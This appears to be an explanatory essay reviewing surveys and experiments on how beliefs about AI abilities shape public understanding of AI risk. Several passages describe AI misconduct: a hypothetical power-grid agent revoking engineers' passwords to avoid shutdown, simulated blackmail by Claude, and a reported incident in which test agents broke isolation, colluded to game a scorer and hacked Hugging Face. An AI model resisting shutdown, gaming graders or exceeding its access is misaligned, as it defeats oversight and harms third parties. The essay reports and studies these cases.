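| Sentences with AI as a thinker or speaker | 190 (3.22%) | 1,011 (2.33%) |
| Articles that mention AGI | 15 (about 1.9%) | 100 (about 1.9%) |

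Both coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. Much of the increase they found came from stories about particular abuses, such as fraud and exam cheating. Vague talk of threats from AI also roughly doubled. The share of articles that mentioned AGI stayed the same, so the rise in talk of danger isn't good evidence that readers heard much more about people losing control of advanced AI.

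Sentences in which AI thinks or speaks became more than five times as common, but AI coverage as a whole grew even faster, so their share of it fell. A person who read all kinds of news would still have seen more of them than before. More than a fifth of the earlier examples were versions of one cliché, about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. Lin writes that coverage shifted towards both danger and anthropomorphism after ChatGPT. These data support the claim about danger, but they support the claim about anthropomorphism only if we ignore how much AI coverage grew.

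Counting human-sounding words is also a crude measure of what journalists believe. The software picked up phrases like "the AI can learn", which is close to ordinary technical usage. When a computer scientist and a social scientist sorted the examples by how strongly they humanised AI, they agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent. Some of the language starts with researchers. Lin cites work which found that computer science papers have become more anthropomorphic over time and that news coverage of them adds to the anthropomorphism.

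### The case that hype does more harm

Many critics think the press makes a dangerous mistake by making AI sound too human. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, object to headlines such as "AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself". They argue that this language leads people to trust chatbots as they would a person with empathy and a sense of responsibility, and point to lawsuits over suicides and killings after chatbot use. They also think the language benefits AI companies, because people blame a chatbot's builders less when it seems to make its own decisions.

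In one example, a mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it became delusional. It produced long, remorseful answers about how it had failed. She had no reason to trust them, since a model's account of its own workings is often wrong. EPIC wants reporters to write that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" and never that it "changed its mind".

The worry about responsibility is reasonable, although blaming the AI doesn't always work. Lin describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information. A tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

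Bender traces the problem to the name of the field, arguing that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use. When John McCarthy and others were planning a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, they needed a term that would tie together a mixed set of problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

EPIC's argument is weaker on what AI can do than on how it sounds. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji say that language models "merely produce the most likely outputs" given their training data, which ignores what models learn from rewards. As evidence that AI is less capable than companies claim, they cite a report that 95 percent of business trials of AI had produced no return, but a capable tool can lose money if a company uses it badly. They also object to a headline about a model's "ability to deceive". If a reporter wrote instead that the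 model produced false statements that helped it complete a task, readers would still learn something important about its abilities.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji don't compare the harm of overstating AI with the harm of understating it. Which is worse may depend on the reader. Overstatement is the greater danger to a lonely teenager who thinks a chatbot loves them, while an official deciding how closely to inspect a new system may be more likely to underestimate it.

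### Which message is more common

Nobody seems to have counted how often the claim that AI only predicts words or cannot reason appears in the news. Ryazanov and colleagues counted language about danger and language that humanises AI, but not claims like these. The articles they studied end in May 2023, two years before Harper's essay and the Apple paper, and they left out sites that require a subscription, such as the New York Times. Piper writes that "Papers love printing this claim", while the reader who defended Harper complains of an inbox full of people announcing what a big deal AI is. Both may be accurately describing what they read.

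The two messages often appear in the same article. A writer can call a chatbot autocomplete in one paragraph and write that it "lied" in the next. Researchers counting these messages would have to check each article for both, and give more weight to statements with more readers, since a popular headline probably reaches more people than a paragraph near the end of a long essay.

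## How denying AI's abilities affects the understanding of AI risk

Some people who work on AI risk think that dismissing the power-grid story because AI only predicts words is itself dangerous. They call the belief behind this dismissal "capability denial", meaning a refusal to accept that AI can do things it demonstrably does. Louis Rosenberg runs an AI company but wants development to slow down. In an essay for Big Think, Rosenberg similarly worries that the parrot story gives the public "a false sense of security" about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

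The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Explanations of severe AI risk assume systems that can plan and act competently.
2. People who think present systems cannot reason infer that future ones won't either.
3. They therefore reject the explanation, or take it to be about something else.
4. Enough people think this way to affect how society handles the risk.

If all of this is right, correcting the public's picture of today's AI would also help people understand the dangers of tomorrow's.

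Rosenberg's attempt at a correction is uneven. The Othello network cited in the essay learned only from lists of moves. The essay says it learned from descriptions of the rules, which makes the result seem less impressive than it was. Rosenberg also asked Google's Gemini 3 how to change a tyre with a broken wrench and some odds and ends. Gemini suggested stiffening a rusty pipe with a water bottle and duct tape and using it as a lever. Rosenberg calls this seemingly creative, but the question had said that the pipe breaks under force, so the lever probably wouldn't shift a tight wheel nut. A sceptic who read only this essay could reasonably stay sceptical, but the computer-checked proofs of 2026 are much better evidence of AI's abilities.

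### Risks that need no reasoning

Some severe risks don't depend on whether AI can plan. Suppose someone wants to spread a disease and uses a model to solve problems in the laboratory. The person supplies the goal and the plan, and the model only has to give correct answers. A database that held the same answers would be just as dangerous.

Over-reliance is another example. If a hospital group lets an AI system set drug doses and the system fails on an unusual kind of patient, people may die because it was less capable than the hospital group thought. Someone who thinks AI only parrots text would be better prepared for this than an enthusiast, and would probably never have let the system set doses.

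*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a study of 16 possible concerns in which the public's top worries were clearly misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. None of these requires an AI with plans of its own. A machine that only imitates text can still be useful to a scammer if it imitates very well.

In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, a reply to an earlier essay by Rosenberg, Bender (2026) argues that the word "denialism" implies that critics of AI are afraid or badly informed, when in fact they are refusing to accept the industry's premises. Bender wants to draw attention to harms that arise when companies build and sell these systems, such as the use of artists' work without permission and the devaluing of people's jobs. The essay shows that people can doubt AI's abilities without ignoring its harms, but it does not answer the narrower worry about losing control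 of AI, because Bender rejects the framing used by "AI doomers" as firmly as the industry's.

Losing control of an AI requires the AI to be competent, but it only has to behave competently, whatever one calls the process behind that behaviour. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk responds to the slogan that chatbots are parrots by saying that if they quickly do work that used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change "irrespective of how the bots are able to do so".

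Mounk also retells the story of world chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1997 loss to IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov expected the machine to make a move that won an immediate advantage but weakened its position later. Deep Blue, which worked by calculating enormous numbers of possible continuations, did not make that move. Hardly anyone thinks Deep Blue understood chess as Kasparov did or cared about winning, but his wrong idea of what such a machine would do still misled him.

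Someone can therefore insist that the power-grid agent does not "really" plan and still be well prepared for it, as long as they expect it might revoke the passwords. Denying AI's abilities matters for safety only if it includes denying what AI will do.

### From present limits to future ones

People who build AI have also reasoned from the limits of present systems. In a survey described by Grace (2017), most of the 118 machine-learning researchers who answered the question thought that people's concerns about future AI risk were largely due to misunderstandings of AI research. In Grace's summary of their most common explanations, the AI of the time looked impressive in a few examples but often failed on slight variations of them, and it needed very well-specified problems. On this view, getting from there to an AI that could even "live a successful life as a rat" seemed wildly ambitious.

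This was a fair description of AI in 2017 but a poor guide to the following decade. By 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Some of the old limits remain, and a slight variation in a word problem did cause models to subtract the small kiwis from the total when their size was irrelevant. But a list of what AI cannot do today doesn't show how long each limit will last.

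Grace suspected that the two sides partly misunderstood each other. Researchers often assumed that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it was likely to arrive, so they thought that people who were worried expected it soon. Two people could agree about the AI of 2017 and how long progress would take, and disagree only about when to start preparing.

A limit of present AI systems is evidence about future ones if they will share its cause. Developers already train AI with rewards, tools and images as well as text, which weakens the argument that language models can never reason because they only learn from text.

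Experts often separate the question of what current AI methods can achieve from the question of whether AI could be dangerous. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only 27 percent agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So about half of the group or more agreed about the risks but did not agree that existing methods are enough (77 + 73 − 100 = 50). One respondent complained that people wrongly assume that those who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

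For the public, the best evidence is the Bryson Gillette survey from autumn 2025, which scored people on how well they knew what AI can already do. If the second premise is right, people with low scores should be less likely to expect very capable AI. They were:

| Share of each group who... | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| expect someone to develop expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
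| call curing diseases a good reason to develop it | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| call AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways a good reason not to | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| call loss of control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |

Low scorers gave less weight to the benefits of AI as well as to the risks. They may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to do much good or harm. Or they may not have been paying much attention, in which case they would get more of the knowledge questions wrong and give lukewarm answers to everything else. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

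Most people who scored low on knowledge of today's AI systems still expected expert-level AI, so poor knowledge seems to weaken that expectation without removing it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 percent of all respondents thought expert-level AI would arrive within two years. They had just read that Google, OpenAI and others were working on it, which probably made it seem closer.

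### What people say when they reject the warning

In 2023 many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why, and 31.2 percent disagreed. The researchers sorted the explanations of those who disagreed by theme, and one explanation could fit several themes.

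| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Only 5.0 percent of those who disagreed, or about 1.6 percent of the whole sample, said that AI wasn't capable of causing such harm. These people typically objected that AI would not be sentient or have emotions, which is different from saying that it cannot reason.

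The true number of deniers may have been higher. Some of those who expected AI to stay under control wrote that it can't do anything without a human telling it to, which is part of the same mistaken picture. Someone who thinks of chatbots as autocomplete might also have written that AI won't cause extinction, or not yet. If we count everyone who gave one of those three answers as a denier, along with those who said AI was not capable, and assume that nobody belonged to more than one group, the total is 58.8 percent of those who disagreed, or about 18 percent of the sample. So in 2023 between 2 and 18 percent of people may have rejected the warning because they thought little of AI's abilities, and even the top of that range is well below a majority.

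Many of the people who cited other problems probably did so because the statement prompted them to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Younger people were much more likely than older people to cite other problems (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent), and many mentioned climate change. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, and may come up with a reason only when asked for one in a survey.

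These answers are also from 2023, before most of the achievements that would make AI's abilities hard to deny. No large survey since then seems to have asked the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that there is little research on how people with different levels of familiarity judge this kind of risk.

Some newer polls offer indirect evidence. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to choose up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was chosen by 55 percent, climate change by 34 percent and a pandemic by 26 percent, so many people still chose dangers that have been familiar for much longer than AI. In another poll, YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various kinds of work. For scientific research, 24 percent said AI was better, 20 percent said it was about equal, and 39 percent said it was worse,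 including 21 percent who said "much worse". People who think AI cannot reason at all would presumably choose "much worse", so probably not much more than 21 percent hold that view.

Campaigners sometimes get a different impression. A volunteer for PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, says the most common objection from students and passers-by is that AI won't be very powerful. People who stop to argue with a campaigner are not a random sample of the public, but they have more time than survey respondents to explain what bothers them.

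The fourth premise could still be true if denial is common among people with unusual influence, such as legislators. None of these surveys measured what legislators think.

### Experts and the off switch

Experts disagree about the risks of AI, so misunderstanding today's AI is probably not the main obstacle to understanding those risks. Field's survey suggests that experts' answers may depend instead on how well they know AI safety research. Respondents reported how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, including "scalable oversight", which covers methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them.

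Among those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of everyone else. The gap was smaller for "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with it, 29 percent thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

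All of these people had more than a passing familiarity with machine-learning algorithms, and two-thirds were academic researchers. So a person can understand the technology very well without ever having considered why an off switch might fail. In the power-grid case, the agent interferes with its shutdown because being switched off would lower its score, a reason that might not occur to someone who knows a lot about token prediction.

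Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing this research. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. People who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Just under a quarter of respondents knew "scalable oversight" well, so the 15 percent is about four people. About one respondent in eleven was a safety researcher, and most of those had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The safety researchers disagreed very strongly with the claim about the off switch, averaging 1.29 on a scale where 1 is the strongest disagreement. Most of them probably also knew the term, and if so, they account for a good part of the gap.

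Only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less than the others about machine learning, which is some evidence of a gap in the other direction. Field describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Each could probably learn something from the other.

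### Whether dislike causes the denial

The argument assumes that people first form a low opinion of AI's abilities and then dismiss the risk, but the low opinion may itself come from disliking AI. Many people dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or object to how companies obtained the training data, and someone who thinks a product is bad for the world can easily come to think it works badly. Some critics also worry that calling a system powerful is free advertising for the company that sells it.

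Mounk gives the example of Jia Tolentino, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that AI was "frankly gross to me" and admitted in the same essay that she had never used ChatGPT. A low opinion of its abilities probably did not come from testing them. Rosenberg, in Big Think, suggests a different motive, that people are more comfortable believing AI is a parrot than believing machines can reason. Bender has replied to this sort of diagnosis that critics are neither frightened nor ignorant. Guessing at critics' motives rarely shows whether they are right, and Mounk and Rosenberg offer only anecdotes.

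The survey evidence doesn't support the idea that disliking AI leads the public as a whole to deny its abilities. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 71 percent of high scorers thought that expert-level AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be built, compared with 45 percent of low scorers. If opposition to AI made people underrate it, the strongest opponents should have had the lowest scores. However, opposing future AI isn't quite the same as disliking today's chatbots, and people earned some of their points by knowing alarming facts.

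Why people underrate AI matters to anyone trying to explain AI risk. A good demonstration should help if they haven't seen what AI can do, but if they underrate it because they dislike it, they may see the same demonstration as marketing.

### Worry is not the same as understanding

In June 2026, 52 percent of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned. Such polls measure only how much people worry, and people who worry a lot can still have an inaccurate idea of what could go wrong.

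People can doubt that AI will ever surpass human intelligence and still think it is dangerous. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025. According to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, 61 percent thought it likely that AI will keep improving but "will never surpass human intelligence". Yet 63 percent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people can no longer control it, and 53 percent thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity.

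At least 24 percent gave both of the first two answers (61 + 63 − 100), and at least 14 percent thought both that AI will probably never outdo us and that it will probably destroy us. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, since a nuclear weapon is dangerous without being intelligent, and people lose control of many things less intelligent than themselves. But it seems more likely that many respondents judged each statement by how it sounded. Either way, a low estimate of AI's ultimate abilities didn't stop them from fearing the worst, which is some evidence against the claim that such an estimate makes people complacent.

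An accurate understanding of AI risk matters most when worried people choose a remedy. Someone who mainly fears faked videos may ask for labels on AI-generated images, and someone who worries about electricity use may oppose a new data centre. Both policies could be sensible, but neither would stop an AI agent from locking out its engineers.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 70 percent of low scorers were concerned about AI's long-term effects. But when asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, they were most likely to choose the technology companies developing it, while high scorers were most likely to choose international scientific organisations. Low scorers may have had less idea of where the danger would come from.

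People can also understand AI risk without being very concerned about it. An engineer might know exactly how an agent could resist being switched off but not worry because the agent has no access to the passwords. It would be a mistake to conclude that this engineer doesn't understand AI risk just because they report little concern in a survey.

### Thinking that AI must hate us

Some people imagine that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious and turns on its makers, as in *The Terminator*. When Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the belief that AI will "develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Overestimating AI in this way can lead to the same conclusion as underestimating it as a parrot.

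Someone who thinks only a conscious machine could be dangerous, and is sure that AI feels nothing, will conclude that AI is not dangerous. In the Rethink Priorities survey, few people called AI incapable of causing extinction, and most of those who did reasoned this way. Many more people could do the same. In the 2026 poll that included the Pope's statement, 83 percent agreed that AI does not feel joy or pain, so a warning that seems to depend on machine feelings gives most people a reason to ignore it. Rosenberg's phrase about a future "filled with rival minds" may sound like such a warning.

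People who expect hatred from AI will also look for the wrong signs. They may be alarmed when a chatbot writes that it is lonely and reassured when it is polite. They may think the solution is to make AI friendly, but an AI with a friendly manner can still have a badly chosen goal. For example, the power-grid agent could apologise to the engineers while revoking their passwords.

According to the idea of instrumental convergence, an AI could have a reason to avoid being shut down without hating people, because staying on helps it achieve many different goals. The power-grid agent can't keep the lights on if it is switched off, and an agent with the goal of sorting parcels or passing an exam would have the same reason to stay on.

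### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident is a good test of different views of AI because investigators have described in detail what the agents did. The main account, from the AI evaluation organization METR, is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research.

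OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents problems from a test of hacking ability. Some of the problems were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Much of what they sent was about how to get a passing score on problems they couldn't solve. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

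The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, although news reports often described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems, but had concluded that the scorer would check how they got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

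Suppose that three people had heard about the test in advance, each with a different picture of AI:

| Picture of AI | What it would lead someone to expect | Safeguards that would seem sensible |
|---|---|---|
| A database | Wrong or outdated answers to some of the problems | Check the stored information and remove anything dangerous |
| Autocomplete | Plausible attempts that break down after a few steps | Filter the text, and have a person read it before anyone uses it |
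| An agent pursuing a goal | Attempts to get a passing score by any available route, including ones that nobody intended | Isolate the agents, restrict what they can reach, watch their actions as they happen, and be ready to stop the test |

Someone who pictures AI as a database would have had no reason to worry about Hugging Face, because a database can't leave the system it is stored on. Removing dangerous information might have made the agents worse at hacking, but it doesn't protect against agents that find things out for themselves.

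People who think of AI as autocomplete would predict a little more of what happened. They could expect a system that has learned from a lot of text about hacking to write hacking commands when put in a hacking test. But they would hardly expect hundreds of agents to divide up the work and keep at it for days. Their main safeguard, having a person read the output, would also have been too slow. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 70,000 messages, without sleeping, would need about eight days to read them.

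All those messages consisted of predicted tokens, but that doesn't help anyone decide how to contain the agents, because it would have been equally true if they had given up on the first morning.

The third picture is right on the main point, that an agent with an impossible task and a strong push towards a passing score may look for another way to get it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports OpenAI's finding that the agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time to work on it. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 percent came from the hardest 22 percent.

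Even so, treating the agents as goal-directed would not have predicted everything they did. The journalists who assumed the agents were after the answers treated them as goal-directed and still got the motive wrong. METR also found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others, which is odd for an agent that pursues only its own score. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If it surprised someone who studies AI risk for a living, we shouldn't expect to forecast such events in detail from any simple picture of AI.

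The agents' most common written reason for joining in was to learn how the scorer worked, so someone who thinks dangerous AI has to be hateful would have misread them. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, so this isn't conclusive, but the agents' messages and actions support the same explanation. The details are also less certain because the investigators had only part of the record, relied heavily on AI tools to read it, which they describe as often unreliable, and let OpenAI remove confidential information. These limitations don't cast much doubt on the broad outline.

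OpenAI's changes since then fit the third row of the table. Forlini reports that the company now does more to keep models away from the internet during testing, and monitors their written reasoning, tool use and actions more closely. Monitoring written reasoning is probably the least reliable of these measures. Someone who had been told only that AI guesses the next word would have trouble seeing why any of them were worth paying for.

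Understanding AI better isn't enough to keep people safe. OpenAI's researchers knew that their agents were not databases, and the company had described reward hacking as a constant problem. They still didn't notice the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face made it public on July 16. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether any of its own data had been affected.

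## Experiments on changing people's picture of AI

Surveys have found that people who know less about AI are less likely to worry about losing control of it, but surveys can't show that one causes the other. Researchers can test this with experiments that randomly assign people to read, watch or try different things. If denying AI's abilities hides its dangers, a description or demonstration that changes what people think AI can do now should change what they expect of it later, which should then change how they judge the risk. Most experiments so far have tested only one of these steps, or have measured whether the description or demonstration changed people's judgment of the risk without measuring the steps in between.

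### The same articles in human-like and neutral words

Critics of human-like language, such as EPIC, assume that it changes what readers believe about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix. The researchers had edited published articles into a human-like version and a neutral one. One passage states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the neutral one. Another 97 people read unedited warnings about AI, including Anthropic's account of simulations in which Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Everyone answered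 questions about AI before and after reading.

The researchers weighed the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results:

$$BF_{01}=\frac{p(\text{data}\mid\text{wording has no effect})}{p(\text{data}\mid\text{wording has an effect})}$$

For views about losing control of AI, the factor was 7.1, meaning the results were about seven times as likely if wording has no effect than if it has one. The results also favoured "no effect" on 11 of the other 12 measures, including whether AI is good for society and whether safety testing works. The evidence is weaker for language models alone. Their factor for loss of control was 1.9, which falls within the range the researchers treated as inconclusive (a third to 3).

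Readers of the neutral version still learned that a new OpenAI model had solved 83 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for earlier models, and that its answers to hard science questions were comparable to those of PhD students. Neither version contained the claim that AI cannot reason. The experiment suggests that readers who get the same facts in different words form much the same opinions, at least right after reading, but it did not test what happens when they get different facts.

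The warnings did shift opinion. People who read them rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower than before on a five-point scale, and they also became less confident in safety testing. Their views on losing control showed no clear change, but this may be due to the questions. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated starker ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, probably for this reason, so it is more informative to compare the groups with one another:

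| What people read | Change in agreement that people could lose control | Change in confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Language models, neutral wording | −0.41 | +0.27 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | −0.69 | +0.13 |

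Hou and colleagues' averages suggest that the subject of the articles mattered more than the wording, although they did not make this comparison themselves. Agreement that people could lose control fell about 0.37 points less among people who read about language models than among those who read about recommendation systems. This 0.37-point difference is three times the gap between the two versions of the language-model articles and, with more than 300 people in each group, is unlikely to be due to chance.

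The kind of system people have in mind seems to affect how they judge the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who has just read about film suggestions, for example, may picture Netflix when a survey asks about this risk. But the articles about language models also mentioned dangers from future models, so we can't tell whether the systems' abilities caused the effect.

An earlier experiment, on trust, also found that wording had little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two health apps, with one described in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. Bender co-wrote the paper, so a wish to defend such language can't explain the result.

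### Machines, tools and companions

Presenting AI as human-like can affect people's picture of it when the presentation goes beyond word choice. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three short videos or no video. All three videos explained how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and described how they produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

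| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Only the companion video had an effect. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and appeared again nine months later in an experiment with 604 new participants. The effect was equally large for cognitive and emotional capacities, so a message that makes AI seem more like a person can also make it seem cleverer. But people who saw the companion video trusted the models' answers less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77).

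Of the three videos, the machine video came closest to the deflationary claim, because it presented language models only as engineered systems. But it did not lower people's ratings of the models' mental capacities, and people who watched it felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video. Learning how a model produces text therefore doesn't necessarily make people deny its abilities, although a video about the mechanism is milder than a flat statement that AI cannot reason.

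In the second experiment, people also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of its responses contradicted themselves. For example, one began with the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there. People gave the same answer as Theta 85 percent of the time when its response was consistent and 62 percent of the time when it was not. Among those who had watched the machine video, agreement with the inconsistent responses was 57 percent.

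The machine video did not reduce people's overall reliance on Theta or make them better at agreeing with it when it was right. They chose Theta's answer 71 percent of the time when it was correct and 80 percent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The video seems to have made people a little more alert to contradictions, which helps only when a false answer contains one.

Ratings of cognitive capacities also fell between the two experiments, from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, although AI improved considerably in that time. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. The researchers also screened the two samples slightly differently, so the fall may not reflect a change in the public.

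These experiments test how a description of AI affects people's beliefs about it, and also how people use its answers. They did not include a question about the risk of severe harm, so they don't show whether those beliefs change how people see that risk.

### Arguments about catastrophe

Other researchers have presented people with the case that AI is dangerous, without first trying to change what they think it can do. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts) describes a poll of about 570 people that she and Nathan Young ran in four rounds in 2024. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave people largely powerless, read one of eleven texts (one was a control), and then gave a new estimate.

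In the first round, AI Impacts found that people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them. The texts included counterarguments, which seem to have been more persuasive than the arguments. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose, but only by 1.3 percent on average. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or chose from a list of ranges. Grace calls the project "small and scrappy", and the results mainly suggest that one short argument has little effect on people's estimates. A commenter on the AI Impacts post proposes adding a reply to each counterargument, since people may be reacting simply to the existence of a counterargument.

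Longer texts may do a little more. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an older experiment that Scott Alexander ran on readers of his previous blog, Slate Star Codex. Their average concern about AI risk rose by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale after they read persuasive essays. However, regular readers of a blog that often discussed AI are not typical of the public.

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect on newcomers to the subject. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents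 estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
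| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but people chose from seven ranges, so it can jump by 20 points when only a few people move up. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

The attendees had chosen to come to a talk on this subject, and their median estimate beforehand was already 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Only about half of the audience completed both surveys. There was no control group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they had just heard a speaker argue for them. Soares also has a stake in the result. The survey included no question about what AI can do today, so we can't tell whether newcomers changed their minds because they learned more about AI's abilities or for some other reason.

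Getting people to act is a different problem from convincing them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

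This method only ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any message would move. A low rank also doesn't mean that people disbelieve a message, since someone can find extinction plausible but doubt that a petition would prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge having no direct evidence of this for AI. They recommend that campaigners begin with everyday harms and then push for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. The test supports beginning with everyday harms, at least for getting attention.

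### Seeing what AI can do

If people underrate AI because they haven't seen what it can do, using it might change their minds about its dangers. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 British adults did three work tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated text. The researchers asked about half to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

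People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. They were no more worried about losing their own jobs, and most had found ChatGPT useful. This result counts against the hope that experiencing AI's abilities will make people take its risks more seriously.

The choice of tasks may explain this result. People who use ChatGPT to tidy up an email see a helpful assistant, and nothing about the task suggests that an agent might lock out its engineers. ChatGPT was also much weaker in 2023 than it is now, and everyone in the experiment already had an account, so few were seeing it for the first time. Haslberger and colleagues did not report whether using ChatGPT changed how capable people thought AI was.

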